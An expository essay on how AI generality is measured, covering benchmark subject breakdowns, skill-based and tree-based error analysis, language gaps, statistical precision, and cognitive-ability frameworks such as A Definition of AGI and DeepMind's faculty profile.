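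Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be the last broad academic exam that AI systems would need. Nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries wrote the questions, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize fund. One task is to list the closed syllables in a Hebrew psalm verse, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. Another is to say how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went forward. Over 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions, which human reviewers narrowed to 2,500 across more than a hundred subjects.

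Models were therefore bound to start with very low scores. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and o3-mini, which answered only the questions without images, scored 13.4%. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it will correctly answer some questions that it failed during selection. For this reason, Phan and colleagues warn against treating small changes in scores near zero as progress.

They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. *Watson & Holmes*, a comparison of human and AI reasoning, reports a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard in early 2026. Several stronger models have appeared since then, so that figure is best read as a minimum for today's record.

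According to Phan and colleagues, a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI or an ability to do research independently. Answering a question that an expert has already made precise is only part of an expert's job, and often the easier part.

The exam also covers its subjects less evenly than "more than a hundred subjects" suggests. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in language models, reports that 976 of the 2,158 questions without images, or 45%, are in mathematics. A model that improved by 20 points in mathematics and nowhere else would gain nine points on this set. If the other 1,182 questions were spread evenly over a hundred subjects, each subject would have about 12. Skarlinski and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse argued in 2025 that about 30% of the official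 answers in chemistry and biology were probably wrong. If so, a model that answered every question in those subjects correctly would score only about 70% on them.

### Scores by subject

The simplest way to break down a total score is by each question's subject label. The figures below are Wang and colleagues' percentages for two OpenAI models on MMLU-Pro. The standard errors are calculated from the number of questions in each subject, assuming the two models' answers are independent.

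| Subject | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 35.9 | 55.0 | +19.1 | 2.2 |
| Physics | 61.0 | 74.7 | +13.7 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics | 62.8 | 76.1 | +13.3 | 1.8 |
| History | 67.7 | 70.1 | +2.4 | 3.4 |
| Psychology | 78.3 | 79.2 | +0.9 | 2.0 |
| Law | 51.2 | 51.0 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| All 14 disciplines | 63.7 | 72.6 | +8.9 | 0.6 |

GPT-4o's overall gain of about nine points was uneven across subjects. It was much better at three subjects that depend heavily on calculation and reasoning, but showed no clear improvement at three that depend heavily on knowledge. This is real progress across several subjects, but it looks more like an improvement in one kind of work than a general one. The large share of technical questions in MMLU-Pro magnified its effect on the total.

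Comparing one model's scores in different subjects is riskier. GPT-4o scored 55% in engineering and 79% in psychology, but the engineering questions may simply be harder. About 93% of them come from a website of worked technical problems, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores largely to the long derivations these problems require. A fair comparison needs human scores on the same questions, or a common scale of difficulty such as the one the ADeLe project builds by rating the demands of each item.

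Scores broken down by subject also give little information about why a system fails. Experts who examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. In one physics problem, the model used the wrong relation for a lens under water. In an engineering problem about boiling water, it added two pressures when it should have subtracted one. Calculation errors could occur in physics, engineering and business, and a breakdown by subject would split them among the three.

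### Scores by skill

Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, therefore grouped questions by the skills needed to solve them. They gave GPT-4o about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and had it write a solution to each, with one skill per step. GPT-4o named each skill at several levels of detail, so a step that involved reading a treble clef also counted as symbol identification, visual recognition and perception. All questions that share a skill form a skill slice, whichever benchmark they come from. After merging near-duplicate skill names, the researchers had 332 slices with at least 100 questions each.

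GPT-4o might have mislabelled the questions, especially those it couldn't answer, so Moayeri and colleagues had three other models judge whether each listed skill was relevant. They mixed in randomly chosen skills to catch a judge that approved everything. The judges accepted 94% of GPT-4o's labels, and people who checked a smaller sample accepted 96%. The rate was about the same for questions GPT-4o had got wrong, perhaps because it is easier to see that a problem needs trigonometry than to do the trigonometry correctly.

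Models with nearly the same overall accuracy differed widely on some slices. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within 0.4% of each other overall, but Gemini was 18% more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Successive models from one company also improved unevenly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly 50% more accurate than Claude 3 Opus on many legal skills, far more than its average improvement.

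Some of these gaps are probably exaggerated, because the researchers picked the largest of several hundred. If three equally good models each got about 60% right, with 100 separate questions for every skill, the gap between one model and the average of the other two would have a standard error of about 6 points. The largest of 332 such gaps would then be around 17 points by chance alone. Chance matters less in the real data, because many slices overlap or have more than 100 questions, and models tend to miss the same questions. But the exact sizes of the most extreme gaps are still not very reliable.

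The researchers' better evidence comes from using the slices to make predictions. For each question, they calculated every model's record on the relevant skills from all the other questions, then sent the question to the model with the best record. This small-scale router was up to 3.2% more accurate than the individual models, and on MMLU-Pro the improvement was between 3.5% and 6.8%. Chance differences between the models' records wouldn't have improved accuracy on questions left out of those records. A model's accuracy on a skill in benchmarks with images also correlated at 0.79 or more with its accuracy on the same skill in MMLU-Pro, which has no images. Part of that correlation may arise only because some skills are hard for every model in any format.

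A low score on a slice still doesn't prove that the skill is weak, since most questions need several skills and a weakness in any of them could have caused the mistake. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by writing short questions about one skill at a time, such as which notes appear in a piece of music, and asking each one five times. Models gave inconsistent answers more often on the skills where their slice scores were low, with a correlation of −0.68. Slice scores are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which skills are weak.

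### Capability trees

A list of skills has no natural level of detail. "Algebra" may be too broad to locate a problem, while "factorising cubic polynomials" may cover only six questions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, get around this by arranging a benchmark's questions in a tree, and choosing the level of detail separately for each weakness. They build it in four stages:

1. A language model describes the capability that each question requires.
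2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into groups with similar numbers, then splits each group again, until every branch ends in a single question.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the names of the groups inside it.

To find weaknesses, the method starts at the top of the tree and tests whether the system's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are below the threshold too. If a system is good at basic arithmetic operations and bad at abstract algebra, the method reports "abstract algebra" rather than "algebra".

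On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric figures with trigonometry. This 26-point difference lies within a single subject, so scores for each subject would not have shown it.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the method could find known weaknesses that they had built into artificial test results. For most lengths of the list of weaknesses, it found them better than two earlier methods did at their best. This is a stronger check than most ways of splitting a benchmark have had, though a language model still decided which questions counted as examples of each weakness.

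A model can also appear weak because of how it is tested. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues ranked 64 models on each branch of a tree built from the site's conversations. On a branch described as covering inclusive and ethical communication, two small models ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests on that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. GPT-4's low rank there was largely a result of voters' preferences and is weak evidence of how well it communicates.

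Trees can also guide training, which complicates their use as evidence of generality. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write new mathematics problems aimed at the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and then trained Llama on them. Its gain on unseen MATH questions was 2.5 times as large as when it was trained on the same number of problems written to cover mathematics in general. A company can therefore train a system on each weak area in its profile until the profile is even, without making the system any better at learning something new. On Chollet's view, at least, an even profile produced this way would be weak evidence of intelligence.

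### Languages and dialects

A test can also keep its subject matter fixed and vary whom it represents. HELM did this within English by measuring how well models predicted tweets in African American English and in white American English. OPT, a large model from Meta, needed about 1.5 bits per byte for the white American tweets and 2.1 for the African American ones, where a lower number means better prediction. Some of the difference could come from what people tweeted about, because the two sets are not translations of each other. Still, the gap is large for two groups who would both be recorded as English speakers.

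Translated benchmarks use the same questions in every language, which avoids the problem of different content. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) applied this method to MMLU-Pro in 29 languages and found score gaps of up to 24.3 percentage points between widely used languages and those with less text available for training. OpenAI had human translators translate MMLU into 14 languages. In its published results, o1 (late 2024) scored about 90% in Spanish and 75% in Yoruba, while GPT-5 (August 2025) scored about 91% and 81%.

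With some 14,000 questions in each language, the narrowing of the gap between Spanish and Yoruba from about 15 points to 10 is much too large to be chance. Errors also fell by a larger proportion in Yoruba. The older model made 2.5 times as many errors in Yoruba as in Spanish, and the newer one made 2.1 times as many, which suggests that the gap didn't shrink only because Spanish had so little room left to improve.

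Translating a benchmark doesn't change what its questions are about. Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Global MMLU* that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of those requiring geographic knowledge concern North America or Europe. A system could get the same score in Yoruba as in English while knowing almost nothing about Nigerian law. Measuring how well a system serves Yoruba speakers would also require questions that Yoruba speakers wrote about their own schools, courts and hospitals.

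Whether a closing gap is a sign of greater generality depends on how the developer closed it. Suppose a company collects much more Yoruba text and its system's Yoruba score rises by six points. The system is now useful to more people, and on a performance-based view such as the one in *Levels of AGI*, it is competent at more tasks. But the company would have to repeat the same method for every other language, so the rise gives little reason to expect improvement in, say, Quechua.

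Suppose instead that the Yoruba score rises with no additional Yoruba text, because the system has become better at applying what it learned in other languages. That would be evidence of something more general, since it would show that learning in one area carries over to another. It would also be a reason to expect improvement in untested languages.

One way to tell these cases apart is for developers to publish how much text they used in each language, so that others can check whether languages that got no more text also improved. One could also teach a system a few invented facts only in Spanish and then ask about them in Yoruba. No Yoruba text would contain those facts, so correct answers would have to come from transfer, as long as the system could already read the questions. OpenAI doesn't publish the amount of Yoruba text behind each model, so one can't tell from its scores why the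 gap has narrowed.

### How many questions each cell needs

 A cell is one subarea, skill or language with its own score. If a system gets a share p of the n questions in a cell right, the standard error of that score is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

At 80% correct with 100 questions, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. A system whose true ability is 80% will usually score between 72% and 88%. When two systems each answer their own set of 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so they have to be 11 points apart before the difference reaches the usual 5% level of significance. (A difference reaches that level if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time.)

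Giving both systems the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a new model and an old one are both right or both wrong on 88 of 100 questions, the new model alone is right on nine, and the old model alone is right on three. The new model leads by six points, and the standard error of that lead is about 3.4 points, instead of the 5.7 it would be if the models had answered different questions. The lead is still not statistically significant, but it is closer to being so.

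Testing many cells at the 5% significance level produces false positives. If a new model is exactly as good as the old one in all 57 MMLU subjects, about three subjects (57 × 0.05 = 2.85) will still appear to have changed. If the subjects are independent, the chance of at least one false change is 95%. A company that announced only the apparent gains could therefore often report progress when the model had not improved.

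The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a significance level of about 0.09% for each subject. That brings the chance of any false change back to 5%, but two systems tested on 100 questions in a subject would then have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant. Zeng and colleagues do not correct their tests for the number of branches they examine. They suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold, so a user who wants to be confident about every listed weakness needs a strict one.

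More questions are the other remedy, and they get expensive quickly. These figures are for scores near 80% and separate sets of questions.

| Questions per cell | Standard error of a score | Gap between two systems that just reaches the 5% level | Questions needed for 57 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 22 points | 1,425 |
| 100 | 4 points | 11 points | 5,700 |
| 400 | 2 points | 5.5 points | 22,800 |
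| 1,600 | 1 point | 2.8 points | 91,200 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, so splitting each cell into four without adding questions doubles the error. If the questions outside mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam were spread evenly, each subject would have about 12, and a score of 38% would have a standard error of 14 points. The benchmark can therefore show progress in its total score but not in most individual subjects. Skill slices ease the shortage of questions by combining them across benchmarks, which gave Moayeri and colleagues 51% more slices of usable size than using one benchmark at a time.

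Evaluators can also get more out of the questions they have by pooling, which means letting the other cells inform the estimate for each one. A cell's pooled estimate is

w × (its own score) + (1 − w) × (the average of all cells), with w = T² ÷ (T² + SE²),

where T is the standard deviation of the cells' true scores. The fewer questions a cell has, the larger its SE and the more its estimate moves toward the average.

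Suppose a system averages 80% over 57 subjects with 100 questions each, and its subject scores have a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Their variance is 6.4², or about 41. Sampling error accounts for 4² = 16 of this, which leaves 25 for true differences, so T is 5 points. Nearly 40% of the variance in subject scores is noise, and the system is less uneven than it looks. The weight w is 25 ÷ 41, or 0.61. A subject with a score of 66% gets a pooled estimate of about 71%. Pooling reduces the typical error from 4 points to about 3. With 25 questions per subject and the same T, it would reduce the error from 8 points to about 4, so pooling helps most when each subject has few questions.

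Pooling works well on average, but it can hide a real weakness in one subject. If the same system's true accuracy in organic chemistry is only 50%, and it scores exactly 50% on the test, its pooled estimate will be about 62%. If the system is also weak in the other branches of chemistry, pooling with those branches instead of all 57 subjects would reduce the problem. If organic chemistry is the only weak branch, the evaluator has to write more organic chemistry questions.

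## Scores built on human cognitive abilities

A test battery can start from the abilities psychologists have identified in people, such as reasoning and memory, rather than from school and professional subjects. Its areas then come from a theory of how people think, not from the exam questions that were free to copy. Two groups of researchers have proposed such batteries for AI. One combines the results into a single AGI score, while the other prefers a profile of results across the abilities.

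### Ten abilities at 10% each

Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on MMLU, and 32 co-authors proposed the single score in *A Definition of AGI*. They define an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They adapted ten broad abilities from CHC theory, weighted each at 10%, and divided most of them into a few narrower abilities. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100%. These are their grades for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), in percentage points of the total.

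| Ability | What earns the 10 points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words (1), reading (3), writing (3), English usage (3) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction (4), deduction (2), understanding other minds (2), planning (1), adapting to unstated rules (1) | 0 | 7 |
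| Working memory | Images (4), text (2), sound (2), combinations of these (2) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | New associations (4), stories and events (3), exact recall (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency (6), avoiding made-up facts (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception (4), generating images (3), reasoning (2), scanning (1) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition (4), voice (3), speech sounds, rhythm, music (1 each) | 0 | 6 |
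| Speed | Ten simple tasks, such as reading and reaction time (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models, so the project's own grades don't cover the models released in 2026.

*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples, and human graders decide whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Some rules are exact. To earn the two points for common sense, a system must score more than 85% on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, and more than 80% on a set of simple moral judgements. It earns all three points for writing if its essay gets 4 out of 6 on the scale of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Other rules require graders to use their judgement, for example to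 decide whether a synthetic voice sounds natural. The paper acknowledges that different graders may reach different totals.

This approach makes it harder for a laboratory to prepare for the test, because there is no fixed set of questions to train on. But a total can move by a point or more depending on how strict the grader is, so a small difference between two models graded by different people means little.

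The score also depends on how much knowledge counts as enough. Science includes physics, chemistry and biology, but a system gets both science points if it achieves the top mark in American high-school AP exams in any two of them. The top mark often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or above. Social science has five subjects and history has four, and again two are enough. A system could therefore get all six points with top marks in six of these twelve subjects, two in each area, and know nothing of the other six. The paper's test is meant to detect only appreciable knowledge, and the knowledge score is no evidence of fine-grained competence.

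GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 comes from seven of the ten abilities. Twelve of those points are for visual processing, auditory processing, and the parts of working memory that involve images, largely because GPT-4, as graded, could neither see nor hear. On a performance-based theory such as *Levels of AGI*, the extra senses are real progress because they let a system do many more tasks. On Chollet's theory, which equates intelligence with efficient learning, the more relevant parts of the test would be induction, adapting to unstated rules, and storing new memories. GPT-5 earned two of the 15 points available for these.

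### When one ability is zero

The total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in mathematics can offset a zero for long-term memory. *A Definition of AGI* warns about this, comparing a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts. It says that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, does not allow this kind of compensation. If any score is zero, the result is zero. Using it sharply lowers GPT-5's overall score. In the table below, each ability is on its own scale of 0 to 100%, and the changes are hypothetical.

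| Change to GPT-5's scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 0% |
| Speed rises from 30% to 40% | 58% | 0% |
| Memory storage rises from 0% to 1% | 57% | 39% |
| Memory storage rises from 0% to 10% | 58% | 49% |
| Memory storage rises from 0% to 30% | 60% | 54% |

The third row shows a practical problem with awarding only whole points. The smallest step in any ability is 10%, so graders can't distinguish a system that stores almost nothing from one that stores nothing. The paper's text describes current models as scoring "near 0%" on memory storage. GPT-5's geometric mean could be 0% or 39%, depending on a difference too small for the grading to detect.

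Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid committing to either kind of mean. If a system's scores on n abilities are s₁ to sₙ, one can define a whole family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, weak areas count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses its limit there, the geometric mean. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean. A system that scores 90% and 10% on two abilities gets 50%, 30% and 18% on these three means, while a system that scores 50% on both gets 50% on all three.

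The final measure is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = ½ × ∫ AGIₚ dp.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". A system gets a high AUC only if it does well on average and has no very weak areas. Fourati applied the measure to the first version of the GPT scores, so the arithmetic mean given here for GPT-5 is 58%.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | AGI_AUC |
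|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The 16% in the middle of GPT-5's row should be zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works when p is negative. The 16% corresponds to a floor of one millionth of full marks. A floor of one thousandth would have given about 31%, and one billionth about 8%. The choice of floor has much less effect on the overall measure, which would be about 22% instead of 24% with a true zero.

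The overall measure is still very sensitive to memory storage. Fourati plots a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean is 61%, only three points higher than GPT-5's, but the formula gives it an AGI_AUC of about 55%, more than double GPT-5's. A company could get most of that increase by adding a modest memory, and a reader who saw only the new score might think the system had improved broadly.

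Fourati penalises weak areas so heavily because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs memories that last. That is a good reason to worry about a system with no long-term memory, but it doesn't apply equally to all ten abilities. A deaf person who got full marks in nine abilities and zero for auditory processing would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but an AGI_AUC of about 38%. A system that scored 40% on everything would rank above them, with an AGI_AUC of 40%, and hardly anyone would accept that ranking as a comparison of general intelligence.

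Taking a geometric mean within each ability makes the problem worse. GPT-5 has full marks for speech recognition but none for speech sounds, rhythm or music, so its auditory processing score drops from about 60% to nearly zero. Its score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70% to 19%, or to 5% without the weights. Fourati takes this as a sign that even 24% is optimistic. A more natural conclusion is that a zero matters only when other abilities rely on the missing one. A better measure would need evidence about which abilities others rely on, perhaps from removing a system's access to one ability and seeing which others get worse.

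Fourati also points out that AGI_AUC is close to the models' scores on hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a difficult successor to BIG-bench. This is weak support because it covers only two models. A percentage of puzzles solved is also not on the same scale as a percentage of general intelligence, since harder puzzles would have lowered the models' scores without changing their abilities.

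In a second test, Fourati applied the formula to 17 benchmarks and four other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and found that models with similar averages could differ sharply in balance. Using the formula this way requires only a set of scores, not a theory of human abilities. He agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends reporting a measure of balance alongside the average.

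### The choice of weights

Even with equal weights, the total score depends on where one draws the lines between abilities. Three of the ten abilities concern memory. If they counted as one, the list would have eight abilities, and GPT-5's total would be higher. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one ability, such as school learning, its total would be lower.

| List of abilities, all with equal weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
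|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 27% | 57% |
| The three memory abilities merged | 29% | 65% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 19% | 47% |

These totals for GPT-5 differ by up to 18 points, even though its abilities are the same in each row. Whether GPT-5 is "more than halfway to AGI" therefore depends on how memory is classified. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that its weights are one of many reasonable choices. It weights the abilities equally to favour breadth, calls the total a convenience that could mislead, and recommends publishing the ability profile alongside it.

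GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. This ranking is therefore much more reliable than either model's distance from 100%, which depends on the weights.

### Google DeepMind's profile

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of weights by not requiring a total. Their main complaint about earlier proposals is that these cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

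- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it.

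Their method has three steps. First, testers give a system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty as far as possible and vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should check them. Ideally, the tasks should also be held out, or kept private so that nobody can train a system on them. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beats 620 of 1,000 people at planning is at the 62nd percentile for planning.

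Burnell and colleagues say the people a system is compared with should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school diploma. They want a wide range of human ability, but they also want people who have the knowledge that adults use in everyday life. If adults with less schooling were included, a system would probably reach a higher percentile on many tasks without having improved.

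Scoring models against people also makes their results comparable across areas, unlike MMLU-Pro's raw subject scores. If people also find the engineering questions harder, a percentile rank among people accounts for that.

One result that Burnell and colleagues discuss is a system beating the median person in all ten faculties. This is a demanding standard, because most people are below the median in at least one faculty. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, close to the average that Ilić and Gignac report for cognitive tests, about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. A system could therefore fail this standard and still have a more even profile than most people.

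So far, the framework is a plan for measurement. The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues drew in March 2026 describe hypothetical systems, so there is no DeepMind figure to compare with GPT-5's 57%. They also warn that a real profile would be uncertain, because the tasks may be poor or may not isolate the intended faculty, and because the same system can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts.

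Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports on a 544-prompt DeepMind benchmark that tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. Consistency matters for the claim of generality because a system that gets each question right nine times out of ten averages 90%, but will get the same question right on all ten attempts only about 35% of the time.

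### What the Kaggle contest produced

Five of the ten faculties had especially few good tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To fill the gaps, DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, contestants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design a benchmark for one of these faculties and try it on leading models. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

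One of the four overall winners was GAUGE, a test of metacognition. According to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' company, Eros Innovation, GAUGE tests whether a model can detect its own uncertainty and whether it then acts accordingly, for instance by declining to answer. The winners tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Testing both abilities is useful because a model could estimate its own confidence accurately and still answer recklessly, which an ordinary accuracy score wouldn't reveal.

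In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes entering the contest's metacognition and executive functions tracks with a partner and winning a prize for their test in the second.

These entries add tests in areas that had few, but creating a test is only the first of the framework's three steps. Before GAUGE could be used in a cognitive profile, someone would have to give it to a representative sample of adults under the same conditions and keep a set of questions private.

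### Tools in place of missing abilities

A system can sometimes make up for a missing ability by using something else. *A Definition of AGI* calls these substitutions "capability contortions" and gives two main examples. The first is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Instead of remembering a company's software from one day to the next, a model can reread all of it at the start of every task. The second is search, which lets a model look up facts it misremembers.

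The paper argues that such workarounds create an illusion of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Search can retrieve a document, but it doesn't give a system a growing memory of its own experience. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis made a similar point in February 2026. In Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he describes models as "kind of frozen" once released and lists continual learning among the remaining obstacles to AGI.

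Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Developers often don't reveal how their systems work, and it may not be possible to separate a model from its tools. Testing the model alone would also give a poor picture of what users get. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

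The right approach depends on the purpose. Suppose an assistant writes notes after each conversation and reads them before the next. If its user only wants to know whether it will remember her nut allergy, it makes no difference whether the information is in a file or in the model's parameters. The difference matters a great deal to someone predicting how the assistant will cope with a new job, because a file that can record an allergy may not hold the kind of skill that an employee acquires over several months but can't write down.

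Testers can check whether notes make up for a system's missing memory by running the same tasks with and without tools, then making the tasks longer. If a system with notes performs as well after 100 sessions as after two, and its costs stay reasonable, the notes are an adequate substitute. If it makes more errors as the file grows, the missing ability still limits it. This test is more informative than a rule that tools never count, which *A Definition of AGI* doesn't apply consistently, since it turns search off for common-sense questions but allows it for current affairs.

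### Whether the same test measures the same thing

Comparisons with people raise a problem that held-out questions can't solve. A test that measures working memory in people may measure something else in a language model. Psychologists call the property that would rule this out measurement invariance. A test has it if two test-takers with the same level of the ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

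P(score | ability, person) = P(score | ability, machine).

A person and a language model might both get full marks for recalling a list of digits, though only the person had to remember them in the ordinary sense. The person has to hold the digits in mind after hearing them, and most people start to forget some at about eight digits. The model usually still has the digits in its input when it answers, so it can copy them.

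GPT-4's grades show a sign of this problem. *A Definition of AGI* gave it full marks for working memory in text, but also cites its imprecise working memory as a reason it could not read long documents or proofread carefully. A person who scored well on working memory would be expected to do at least reasonably well at those tasks. The paper notes that long-context improvements show up under reading comprehension instead. This helps readers interpret the profile, but it also means that the "working memory" score leaves out part of what its name suggests.

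A low score can also suggest a broader weakness than a model has. GPT-4 scored zero on letters and words, a category with questions such as how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". A literate adult who couldn't answer would probably have a serious reading problem. GPT-4 may have failed because it processes text in tokens, which are chunks that usually contain several letters. The failure matters to anyone who needs letters counted, but it is not evidence of the general difficulty with reading that it would suggest in a person.

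The pattern of scores can reveal such differences even when the averages are the same. Suppose nearly everyone who averages 70% on two reading tasks gets about 95% on counting letters and 45% on summarising a hard article. A model that gets 45% on counting letters and 95% on summarising has the same average. But no level of human reading ability produces that pattern, so it would be misleading to say that the model reads as well as those people.

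To test for invariance between two human groups, psychologists fit the same statistical model to both. They check whether each item is related to the ability equally strongly in both groups (equal loadings) and whether people with the same ability have the same expected score on the item in either group (equal intercepts). If only the loadings match, researchers can reasonably compare differences within each group, but not the groups' levels. A claim that an AI system has reached the human level in memory requires both to match. Running this check on machines would require results from many different AI systems, because researchers can't estimate how items vary together from one system's scores.

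The two frameworks offer partial protection. *A Definition of AGI* tests many narrow abilities to make it harder to succeed by an indirect route, and recommends rephrasing questions. Burnell and colleagues want several tasks in different formats for every faculty, and they list failure to isolate the faculty as a source of uncertainty. If a model remembers digits well but forgets them when they appear one at a time among other tasks, varied formats will expose the weakness. They won't help if every format lets the model use the same shortcut. Until there is better evidence of invariance, it is safer to say that a system matches people on a set of memory tasks than that it has a human level of memory.

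### Whether machines need human abilities

The list of abilities may be wrong for AI. Some items seem to reflect human bodies and schooling. *A Definition of AGI* gives one point for moving a mouse pointer quickly and another for judging music, but an AI agent might operate a program through its code and never need a pointer. A list based on people can also omit useful machine abilities, such as coordinating a thousand copies of oneself.

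Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to artificial systems, and that artificial systems will probably have cognitive processes that people lack. They defend their list as a practical starting point, not a definitive account of cognition. They also judge only what a system achieves, so a machine doesn't have to remember or plan the way people do. *A Definition of AGI* has a simpler defence, which is that it aims to define human-level AI and people are the only existing example of general intelligence. It explicitly does not claim to predict how much work AI will automate.

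That defence works for a definition. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult across human abilities, then a test should measure those abilities, and a machine that can't judge music does fall short in one respect. But a missing ability doesn't necessarily make the machine less useful or less able to cope with new tasks. A machine with full marks might also be less dependable than a person on a task outside the battery, because engineers could have trained each of its abilities separately.

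## Correlations between abilities across models

Instead of starting from a list of human abilities, researchers can collect many models' scores on many tests and see which scores rise and fall together. If models that do well in law also tend to do well in chemistry and planning, the scores form a positive manifold, which Gignac and Szodorai equate with general intelligence. The correlations are useful even to someone who rejects that definition, because a model's law score helps predict its chemistry score when the two are strongly correlated.

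### From a table of scores to a general factor

Principal component analysis and factor analysis are related methods for summarising such correlations. Both start from a table with one row per model and one column per test. The percentages here are invented.

| Model | Law | Chemistry | Planning | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 40 | −1.6 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 | −1.3 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 30 | −0.8 |
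| D | 60 | 70 | 70 | 2.0 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 60 | 1.6 |

Principal component analysis produces the last column and then looks for further patterns:

1. Put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. All three tests here have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 14.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 0.8 for law and chemistry, and 0.6 for planning with either of them.
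3. Find the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The weights are 0.60 for law, 0.60 for chemistry and 0.54 for planning. This sum is the first principal component, and it accounts for 78% of the variance in the table.
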